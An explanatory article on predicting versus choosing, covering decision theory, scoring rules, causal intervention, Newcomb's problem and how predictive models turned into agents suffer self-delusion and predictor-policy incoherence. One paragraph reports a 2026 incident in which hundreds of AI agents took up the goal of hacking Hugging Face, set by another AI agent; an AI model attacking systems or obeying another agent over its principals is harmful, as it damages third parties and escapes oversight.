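# Predicting an Outcome and Acting to Bring It About: The Distinction and Its Application to AI Systems

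## Predicting and choosing: the basic difference

Predicting an outcome means saying how likely it is, while choosing means selecting an action because of what it would bring about. A meteorologist predicts rain, and a commuter who hears the forecast chooses whether to carry an umbrella. Philosophers of action study the distinction to understand how an intention differs from a belief about the future, and decision theorists study it because a choice under uncertainty has to draw on predictions. The distinction has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence because large language models start out as predictors of text, and developers now run many of them as agents that write software and operate other programs. People who rely on such a system have reason to ask whether it still only predicts or has begun to act for the sake of results.

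### The shopper and the detective

The standard illustration comes from *Intention* (1957), in which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. If both lists have "butter" on them but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has made a mistake in what he did, while the detective has made a mistake in his record. Replacing "butter" with "margarine" on the list would correct the detective's mistake but not the shopper's. As Michael Thompson puts it in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective corrects a mismatch by altering the list and the shopper by altering the contents of the basket.

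One cannot tell which kind of list it is just by reading it. That depends on how its owner uses it, and in particular on what he would do if he found a mismatch. It doesn't matter much who wrote the list. If the man's wife gave it to him, it is an order rather than an expression of his own intention, but buying the margarine is still his mistake.

Philosophers now call this contrast direction of fit, a phrase Anscombe did not use. A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire or an intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts mental states this way, putting believing, suspecting and expecting in one group and desiring, wishing and hoping in the other. A prediction belongs with the beliefs, since a forecast of a dry day is wrong if it rains.

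This distinction is harder to turn into a definition of belief and desire than it looks. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive and dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001) gave counterexamples in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road but still believes the road is dry. A fair-weather fan really wants the team to win but stops wanting it as soon as the team starts losing. One could repair the account by counting only perceptions that the person accepts as accurate, but accepting a perception already means believing something, so the definition would be circular. Sobel and Copp also reject the version that uses "should". They point out that a belief should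 be true while a desire can at best be satisfied, and that the difference between truth and satisfaction is what needed explaining.

These objections seem right when applied to direction of fit as a theory of what beliefs and desires are made of. They don't undermine the shopping list example, where the only question is what would count as correcting an error, and the answer is plain. But they do suggest that we shouldn't expect a simple test for the direction of fit of an inner state, whether a person's or a machine's.

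Sentences about the future can be ambiguous in the same way as the list. "I'm going to miss the train" may be an estimate, which the speaker would naturally support with evidence, such as a late bus. It may also announce a plan to stay for another drink, which the speaker would support with a reason for staying. Anscombe used this difference in justification to separate expressions of intention from estimates of the future. She used the word "prediction" broadly, to cover both of these and orders. In the narrower and now more common sense, a prediction assigns a probability to an outcome, and predictions are judged by how well their probabilities match what happens.

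### What a choice needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example with numbers that shows what a choice requires on top of a prediction. Someone planning a long walk thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker will stay dry but encumbered whatever the weather. Without it, the walker ends up either wet or dry and unencumbered. To compare the two acts, the walker needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much he or she prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is then the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome o is if the walker does A:

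EU(A) = Σ P(o, if A) × U(o)

The table gives the result for two walkers who have the same forecast and different utilities.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker takes the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First walker leaves it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second walker takes the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second walker leaves it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The first walker should take the umbrella and the second should leave it at home. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, with dry and unencumbered at the top and wet at the bottom, but the choice also depends on how much better each walker considers one outcome than another. If p is the probability of rain, the first walker does better with the umbrella when 5 is more than 10(1 − p), which means when p is above one half. The second does better with it when 4 is more than 2p + 8(1 − p), which means when p is above two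 thirds. A forecast of 0.6 falls between these two thresholds.

The usual way to find such numbers is to offer a person a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, then find the odds at which the person is indifferent between the lottery and having the middle outcome for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Leaving the umbrella at home is such a lottery. The first walker is indifferent when the chance of staying dry is one half, so staying dry but carrying the umbrella is halfway up that walker's scale, compared with a third of the way up for the second walker.

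None of this affects the forecast. The probability of rain is 0.6 for both walkers and for a farmer who hopes for rain. A meteorologist who raised the figure because listeners hate getting wet would be letting a ranking of outcomes influence a number that should not depend on one. Choosing, by contrast, requires a prediction for each option and a ranking of the outcomes. When the outcomes are uncertain, the ranking must also include how much better one outcome is than another.

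Someone who has compared the outcomes once may settle on a rule, such as taking the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 0.5. Such a rule is a policy, which gives the next action, or a probability for each action, based on what its user has observed so far. A policy does not have to include the reasons behind it. A child can follow a note on the front door about umbrellas without comparing any outcomes, and to an observer the child's behavior will look the same as that of the parent who compared them.

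For the umbrella, a single forecast serves both options, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast this with a policymaker in a drought who is considering a rain dance. They write the payoff π as a function of the decision X and the weather Y, and split the effect of the decision on the payoff into two parts:

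dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first part is the direct benefit of the decision, which depends on the weather. An umbrella is useful only if it rains, so evaluating this part requires predicting Y. The second part is the benefit from changing the weather, which is zero for an umbrella. Evaluating it requires knowing what the decision causes. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends on whether it brings rain. Even an accurate forecast of rain won't show whether it does, because that requires knowing what happens when someone intervenes, that is, sets a variable from outside.

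The same authors applied the umbrella case to hip and knee replacements. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation does little good to a patient who dies within the year. Using earlier insurance claims from patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program that covers older people, they predicted who would die between one and twelve months after the operation. About 4% of all patients died in that period, as did 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving those patients' operations to eligible people at lower risk averted 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million. The statistical model estimated the probability of death, and the researchers made the judgment that such operations are a waste. They also left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused some of them, and they wanted to predict how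 long patients would live apart from the operation's effects.

### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster's job is to be accurate, the scoring method shouldn't reward reporting probabilities the forecaster doesn't believe. Glenn Brier took up this problem for weather forecasts in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gets a worse expected score.

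The strictly proper rule that matters most for language models is the logarithmic score, or log loss. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Suppose that a forecaster believes in a 0.6 chance of rain. With natural logarithms, the expected penalties for reporting 0.6 and for exaggerating to 0.9 are:

Report 0.6: 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673  
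Report 0.9: 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.984

The bolder forecast does better on wet days but so much worse on dry days that it loses overall. In general, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports r expects a penalty of −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r), which is lowest at r = q. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that the penalty becomes infinite when an outcome with a forecast probability of zero occurs.

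Some sensible-looking scoring rules lack this property. The linear score, for instance, is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 expects to score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by reporting that belief, and 0.6 by announcing that rain is certain. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives the linear score as an example of an improper rule, because it rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of whatever they think is most likely.

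Developers train a base language model with log loss. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The sky was dark, so she took her", it might assign 0.5 to "umbrella" and 0.3 to "coat". The loss is then 0.69 if the text continues with "umbrella" and 1.20 if it continues with "coat". The training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result behind this method, which is that the average penalty under a strictly proper score, such as log loss, is lowest only when the forecasts equal the true probabilities of each outcome given the context. A real model with limited data only approaches this minimum.

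The text already exists during this training, so the next word stays the same whatever probability the model gives to "umbrella". The model therefore cannot lower its loss by making the text easier to predict. To generate new text, a separate program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the model again.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning scores actions by their results. A learner observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happened. Training then changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The learner has no correct answer to compare its action with. If it takes the umbrella, it gets a score for that choice but not for leaving the umbrella at home, so it has to try different actions to discover which are better. Rewards may also come late, so training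 usually maximizes a sum over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists learning from consequences as one of the field's central questions. Developers use reinforcement learning in much of the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent, so a single language model has often gone through both kinds of training.

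Textbooks in this field use "prediction" and "control" in a special sense. Bista, for example, has one section on "Monte Carlo prediction" and another on "Monte Carlo control". Prediction means estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn, for instance by running it many times and averaging. Control means finding a better policy. If the first walker always leaves the umbrella at home and 60% of days are wet, prediction is working out that this policy earns 4 a day on average. Control is switching to always taking the umbrella, which earns 5. A rain forecast is a prediction in the ordinary sense but not in this one. Engineers also use "control" to mean holding a quantity at a target.

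### When an output might be an action

Any predictor's output is also an event in the world. A weather forecast on the radio can lead people to leave a beach. A token from a language model may complete a command to delete a file, which the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model, then carries out. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats this question as still open to dispute. One can similarly ask what the difference is between a file being deleted and a model deleting it.

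An output can have effects without being chosen to bring them about. The detective's record might end the shopper's marriage, but he wrote "butter" because he thought the man had bought butter. If he had written it to end the marriage, the same word would have been an act against the shopper. This suggests asking whether an output would have been different if its effects had been different. A system whose actions depend on their effects in this way is an agent.

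The mathematician Lionel Levine thinks AI agents can have goals, although some people say that software has none and that any goal belongs to the human operator. He accepts that view for calculators and compilers. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which another AI agent, not a human, had given them. On this view, agency comes in degrees, with a thermostat near the bottom and a chess engine some way above it, but we lack a definition of "goal" precise enough to measure. A language model that has learned to predict what an agent would write next is hard to place on this scale, because its output may be word for word what the agent would have written. It is therefore unclear when that output should be called an action.

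## Observing an action and taking it

Whatever we call a model's output, it matters whether the model is predicting what someone else will do or a program is about to execute its output. Learning that someone took an action and taking it oneself can justify different predictions about what happens next. The formula for expected utility doesn't distinguish these cases, because it weights each outcome by its probability "if A", which can mean "if I learn that A happened" or "if I make A happen".

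### Reading a barometer and setting one

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) distinguished P(y | x), the probability that Y = y given an observation that X = x, from P(y | do(x)), the probability that Y = y when someone deliberately holds X at x. In his example, one person reports that a barometer's needle stands at "low", and another reports having pushed it there. Both reports describe the same position, but only the first is evidence of an approaching storm.

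An invented example of 100 days on a stormy coast shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Air pressure is low on half of the days, the barometer matches the pressure nine times out of ten, and storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of high-pressure days.

| Air pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 45 | 36 |
| Low | High | 5 | 4 |
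| High | Low | 5 | 1 |
| High | High | 45 | 9 |

The barometer reads low on 50 of the 100 days, and storms come on 37 of those 50, so P(storm | low reading) is 0.74. If someone pushes the needle to "low" every morning, storms will still come on 50 of the 100 days, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is 0.5.

Both figures are averages of the same two numbers, the chance of a storm under low pressure and the chance under high pressure. Only the weights differ:

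Reading observed: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74  
Reading set by hand: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A low barometer reading normally raises the probability of low pressure from 0.5 to 0.9. If someone has pushed the needle there, the reading carries no information about the pressure, so the probability stays at 0.5. Statisticians call air pressure a confounder, or common cause, because it affects both the reading and the storm.

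Pearl's general method starts from a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The probability of a complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. For the barometer the product is

P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

An intervention on the reading removes the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged. On the graph, it deletes the arrow from pressure to reading. Levine defines an intervention the same way, but lets the intervener choose either a single value or a probability distribution. Setting the needle by tossing a coin would then also be an intervention, which is closer to what happens when a program draws a model's output at random.

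Anyone who already knows the air pressure can ignore how the needle reached its position. On low-pressure days, storms followed 36 of 45 low readings and 4 of 5 high ones, which is 80% in both cases. Pearl shows that, in general, observing that X = x and setting X to x lead to the same probabilities when the direct causes of X are given. The probabilities can differ only when the person making the prediction doesn't know those causes.

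The table alone doesn't determine what an intervention would do. The same counts could come from a magical barometer whose reading controlled the air pressure, and pushing that barometer's needle to "low" would bring a storm with probability 0.74. As Pearl points out, a full set of probabilities determines how to update on any observation, but not on an action. Predicting the effect of an action also requires knowing what causes what.

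The value of a fact also depends on whether someone observes it or brings it about. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of wet ground during a drought. Finding the ground wet is excellent news, because it has probably rained, but watering the ground leaves the drought as bad as before.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, many philosophers think a person should choose an act for what it indicates, even though the act can't cause it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The night before, a predictor scanned the person's brain. If it expected the person to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it expected the person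 to take both, it left the opaque box empty. Its past predictions have almost always been right.

Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, works the problem for a chooser who is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, whichever option he or she takes, and who cares only about the money. Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by P(outcome | act), which gives:

Opaque box only: 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000  
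Both boxes: 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

So they take only the opaque box. With these payoffs, they do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theorists object that the money is already in the box or it isn't. If q is the probability that the million is there, that probability is the same for both options, because nothing the chooser does now can affect it:

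Opaque box only: q × $1,000,000  
Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several ways of defining the probabilities in this calculation. For example, Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 to use the probability that a state would hold if one were to perform the act. These definitions all give the same answer to Newcomb's problem, as does P(outcome | do(act)).

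Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure as the barometer example. The chooser's state of mind the night before influences both the prediction and the choice, just as air pressure influences both the storm and the reading. Taking one box is therefore a sign that the million is there. A causal decision theorist sees taking one box to get rich as like pushing the barometer's needle to "high" to get good weather.

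The case for taking one box is that people who do so leave with $1 million, while people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. Schwarz gives the usual reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class didn't make them rich. The people who took one box already had $1 million in front of them and would have left with $1,000 more if they had taken both. He also imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the chooser knows the advice in advance, and it seems odd to ignore it.

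Brian Skyrms noticed in 1982 that evidential decision theory can also recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the chooser pays $100,000. Someone who can see the contents learns nothing more about them by choosing, so even an evidential decision theorist would then take both boxes. A good predictor would have foreseen that and left the box empty. By the evidential calculation, staying ignorant is worth about $950,000 and looking about $51,000, so the chooser should pay. It is hard to see why anyone should pay so much to avoid learning a fact that is already settled.

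Causal decision theorists also face an awkward consequence, since they expect to come away with less money and know why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one answer, which separates the act from the disposition to perform it. Someone who expects to face a predictor would benefit from becoming the kind of person who takes one box, because that disposition influences the prediction. Taking both boxes can still be the better act once they have been filled. This answer seems right, but philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years without agreeing.

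Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about what to expect. The forum post *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* points out that someone who has chosen both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but not yet opened them, would bet that the opaque one is empty. A causal decision theorist therefore accepts P(outcome | act) as a prediction and rejects it only as a guide to choice. Using it as a guide also requires assigning probabilities to one's own options, which some philosophers think a person cannot do while still deliberating.

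More ordinary cases have the same structure. Tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, and that smoking is harmless. Schwarz supposes that someone believes this, values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking. Abstaining then has a higher evidential expected utility (−2) than smoking (−7), even though this person believes that abstaining does not prevent cancer. The causal expected utility of smoking is higher than that of abstaining by 1.

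Evidential decision theorists answer with the tickle defense. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, a person can notice the desire, and lighting the cigarette then provides no further evidence about the gene. The two probabilities of cancer become equal, so an evidential decision theorist can smoke too. This argument applies Pearl's result about known causes to one's own act. The defense works only for people who know their own motives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theories can still disagree when a predictor knows more about someone's decision-making than that person does.

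Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour drew a different lesson, which Schwarz describes in a separate discussion. They thought that everyone should calculate with conditional probabilities, and that the two camps disagree about whether a choice counts as an intervention. On their view, the dispute is about whether hidden causes shaped the choice rather than about rationality. This can be very hard to determine when a person chooses, but it is usually much easier when a program draws a model's output at random.

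### A trader without the signal

Suppose a model has learned to predict an expert's next action from records of the expert at work. Turning the model into an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts fails in general, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations*, because the expert may have acted on information that the records leave out. The expert's action is then evidence about that information, but the same action drawn from the model isn't, because the model generated it without the information.

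*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an expert stock trader who has a private signal showing whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so every trade makes a profit. The records show the trades and the profits but not the signal.

If rises and falls are equally common, a model that fits these records perfectly gives "buy" and "sell" a probability of one half each. After either one, it gives "profit" a probability of 1. Both predictions are correct about the expert. Now let a program draw an action from the model and place the order. The draw has no connection with the signal, so the stock rises after half of the purchases:

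P(profit | buy) = 1  
P(profit | do(buy)) = 1/2

The model will still predict a profit with certainty after its own purchase. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and Douglas and colleagues call it an auto-suggestive delusion. The private signal is like the air pressure, and a purchase sampled from the model is like a needle that someone has pushed.

The error gets worse over a series of actions, because each action becomes an input to the next prediction. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model includes these figures but not which machine is best, so it starts with a probability of 1/5 that any given machine is the best.

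Suppose the model first draws machine 3, plays it, and wins nothing. If the calculation treats that play as the expert's, the play favors machine 3 over any other by six to one, and the loss counts against it by three to one. Together they favor machine 3 by two to one, so its probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3 despite the loss. If the calculation treats the play as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the probability falls to 1/13.

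In two of the three simulated runs of the first kind, the model spent most of its plays on a wrong machine. In one of those two, it played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs that treated past plays as interventions, the model played the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds. Three runs are too few to measure how often the failure occurs, but the arithmetic shows why it occurs.

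The remedy is for the model to update on the results of its actions and not on the actions themselves. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." The result is an established procedure called Thompson sampling, in which the model draws a guess about the hidden fact from the current probabilities and then acts as the expert would if the guess were right.

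Something similar could happen in a language model, because its earlier output becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next word. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't have enough information to say who wrote a research paper but happens to produce the name "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was. Once the name appears, further text that treats Maxwell as the author therefore becomes more likely, even though the name was drawn at random. This could explain why a model sticks to some of its false statements, but it doesn't measure how many.

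The amount of damage depends on what the model can observe. If the trader's signal appears in the records and the model also receives it when it acts, the model makes the same prediction whether it buys or observes a purchase. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and large when they are ambiguous.

### Training on what actually happened

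Ortega and colleagues propose correcting the problem during training, using an expert who can see the hidden information. The model draws an action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done in that position. Log loss applies to the probability the model gave the expert's action, but the episode continues from the model's own action. Recordings can't replace the expert because, if the expert bought and the model sells, the recording doesn't show what the expert would have done after a sale.

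Douglas and colleagues show that training the model on the results of its own actions can remove the delusion without an expert. In the model's own trading records, half of the purchases lose money, so the retrained model predicts a profit after buying with probability one half. This forecast is correct, but the model still lacks the signal it needs to choose better between buying and selling, so it still profits only half the time.

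The results used for retraining have to come from the world, not from the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text enters the data used to retrain it, the training will only confirm its errors. In the trading example, if the model generated both the "buy" line and the "profit" line, its records would show a profit after every purchase, and retraining on them would leave its false certainty in place.

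### Conditioning on a win

A common way to get good actions from a predictor is to ask it what a successful agent would do. For example, the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns to predict sequences of states, actions and rewards. The user then sets the reward to a high value and samples actions likely to accompany it. A user can do the same with a model of game records by putting a "win" marker at the start and letting the model continue.

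This can go wrong even if the model knows everything about the game. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and any sequence that starts with a diamond but includes a heart later always loses.

Suppose that the training records come from players who choose every card at random. Half of them open with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, so they contribute 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 to the overall chance of winning. The half who open with a heart contribute 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Among winners, the share who opened with a diamond is therefore

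(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

A model conditioned on winning opens with a heart two times out of three. If it opens with a diamond, it plays diamonds in both remaining rounds, because every winner who opened with a diamond did. Its expected reward is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is well above the random players' 3/8 but below the 1 it would earn by always playing three diamonds.

The model correctly predicts that random players do better after opening with a heart. But the chance of winning after a diamond was 1/4 only because those players chose the later cards at random, and it rises to 1 when the conditioned model chooses them. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. The model opens as if a less competent player will finish the game, so it tends to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row.

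In a more varied set of records, the opening can also be evidence about who is playing. If a few experts and many beginners start with the same risky move, someone who plays it is probably a beginner, so a model conditioned on winning will tend to avoid it. The hidden variable in this case is the player's policy, whereas in the stock trader example it was the signal.

### Repeated retraining

Now let the conditioned model play many games, keep the ones it wins, and train a new model on those. Let p be the chance that the current model opens with a diamond. After the first round of conditioning, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so the share of wins that opened with a diamond is

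p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

Each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond against a heart, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, 4:1 and so on. If p is the probability of a diamond at a given stage, the expected reward at that stage is p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2.

| Policy | Chance of opening with a diamond | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
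| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| Retrained four times | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The first step lowers the probability of a diamond opening, even though it raises the expected reward. After that, both rise toward 1. This happens without any new information about the rules, because the model's records now show how well a diamond opening works when the player follows it up correctly.

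Douglas and colleagues prove that the process leads to an optimal policy under the following assumptions. The task has a fixed starting state, finitely many states and actions, and a fixed number of steps. The reward is either 0 or 1 and depends only on the last state and action. The policy can observe the state, and the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every state.

The proof is easiest to follow for a task with a single action. If π₀(a) is the starting probability of action a, and P(win | a) is the chance that it wins, then after k rounds

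πₖ(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ

The probability of taking any action with a lower chance of winning than the best one therefore shrinks toward zero. An action that starts at zero probability stays there, so the starting policy has to include every action. For longer tasks, the proof works backward from the last action, which becomes optimal first. The records then correctly reflect what the action before it can achieve, so that action becomes optimal next, and so on back to the first.

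The theorem does not establish how quickly training shifts the odds between actions. If one action wins 51% of the time and another 50%, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by only 1.02, so doubling them takes about 35 rounds. The theorem also assumes that every round of training reproduces the winning games exactly, which a real model with limited data can only approximate.

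### The experiments

Douglas and colleagues tested both effects on small transformers, the type of network that underlies large language models. To test the delusion, they used a padlock with 15 switches that opens when all the switches match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. A model could learn the first ten positions from their games but could only guess the last five.

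The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the model's predicted probability of the lock opening was from the correct one. A forecaster who is certain of something that has a true chance of one quarter gets a divergence of about 1.39. The model scored 1.3863 after training on the experts' games and 0.1773 after further training on its own games, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. This fits the example of the stock trader, whose forecasts improve after retraining while the hidden information stays hidden. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of locks, so the first model had still learned a great deal from the experts' games.

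For the second effect, the researchers trained a Decision Transformer-style model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, let it play 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, and trained it further on the results. They then repeated the process. With 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a draw, the conditioned model's average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there, even though it had moved first in all the games used for retraining.

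These results support the prediction that retraining improves play, but they don't show the model approaching the optimum. Even after two rounds, it won no more than five games in six against a random opponent. Under the theorem, the gap between the conditioned and unconditioned models should eventually vanish, but when the model moved first, the gap went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then up to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't require the gap to shrink at every step, but two rounds are too few to tell whether it would vanish.

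Both failures occur even in a model that predicts its training data perfectly. Making the model larger or giving it more records of the same kind would therefore not remove them, but training it on the results of its own actions can. Developers already do something like this when they use reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an assistant, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason such training makes models more capable. They left tests on full-scale language models to future work. Their theorem is a reason to look for these failures first in base models, but it can't show how large they are in an assistant, because an assistant's training doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

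Douglas and colleagues also raise the possibility of deliberately keeping these failures. A developer might choose training data so that a powerful model acts as if it had less control over the world than it does, or as if it could not carry out certain long plans. Based on their results, this limit would weaken once someone trained the model on the outcomes of its actions.

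## Predicting one's own choice

A model that imitates a stock trader starts out predicting someone else's actions. People deciding what to do can also try to predict what they will choose, but they are still free to choose differently. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense for people to assign probabilities to their own options while they are deciding. The answer matters to evidential decision theorists, who weight outcomes by P(outcome | act). This is usually defined as P(outcome and act) / P(act), which includes a probability for the act itself.

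### Knowing by deciding

Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that people normally know what they will do by deciding to do it, not by examining evidence about themselves. They thought that someone who relies on such evidence, as in "I'll lose my temper at the meeting, because I always do", implies that the act is at least partly involuntary.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case that separates the two kinds of knowledge. A volunteer lets neuroscientists implant a chip that can control the volunteer's thoughts and behavior. The neuroscientists say they will use it to make the volunteer go for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them, and so predicts the walk without having decided to take it.

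Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing gives no option a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that the person gives the options no probabilities at all. Levi applied both only to the choice at hand, so a diner hesitating over the wine list may still think it 70% likely that she will order red next week.

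*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) describes some odd consequences of the strong thesis. The hesitating diner surely thinks she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Under the thesis, if she had a probability for ordering red wine this morning, it has to vanish when she picks up the wine list and reappear when she puts it down. The thesis also rules out probabilities for some events other than the choice itself. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. He can't have a probability for her worrying, because it would fix his probability for going to Iraq.

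### Spohn's betting argument

Spohn and Levi supported the strong thesis by thinking about bets. If someone would just as soon buy as sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains, the person's betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Many decision theorists identify this rate with the person's probability. Spohn's argument of 1977 then runs as follows:

1. A person's probability for an event is the person's fair betting rate for it.
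2. Whether to accept a bet on one's own act depends on the net gain from winning, not on the ratio of price to prize.
3. So people have no fair betting rates for their own acts, and therefore no probabilities.

To see why Spohn believed the second premise, suppose that the diner values white wine $4 more than red. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. She takes the bet and orders red, because the $5 she gains is more than the $4 she loses by giving up white. If the bet instead cost $4 and paid $6, she would gain only $2, so she would decline it and order white. She accepts only the first bet, even though the ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both cases.

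Rabinowicz replies that the $10 bet is attractive only if she is sure she will order red after taking it. If she might order white out of habit, she could lose $10. The second premise therefore assumes she is certain she will act rationally. If she can also work out which act is rational, she is certain what she will choose, which the weak thesis rules out.

He then repairs the argument by supposing only that she will probably follow through. Ordering red was improbable before the offer and becomes probable once somebody makes it, so the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. But a bet on next week's wine does the same, and Levi allowed probabilities for next week. One could stipulate that she forgets the bet as soon as she takes it, so that it gives her no motive. The bet could then measure the probability for next week but not the one for tonight, because she has no time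 to forget a bet she accepts while ordering.

Rabinowicz concludes that the fault lies in the first premise. Hájek agrees, noting that he is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so. In 2002, James Joyce also blamed the argument's method of measuring belief. This reply seems right, because measuring a belief can change it without showing that there was no belief before, just as a hot thermometer can warm a thimbleful of water that already had a temperature.

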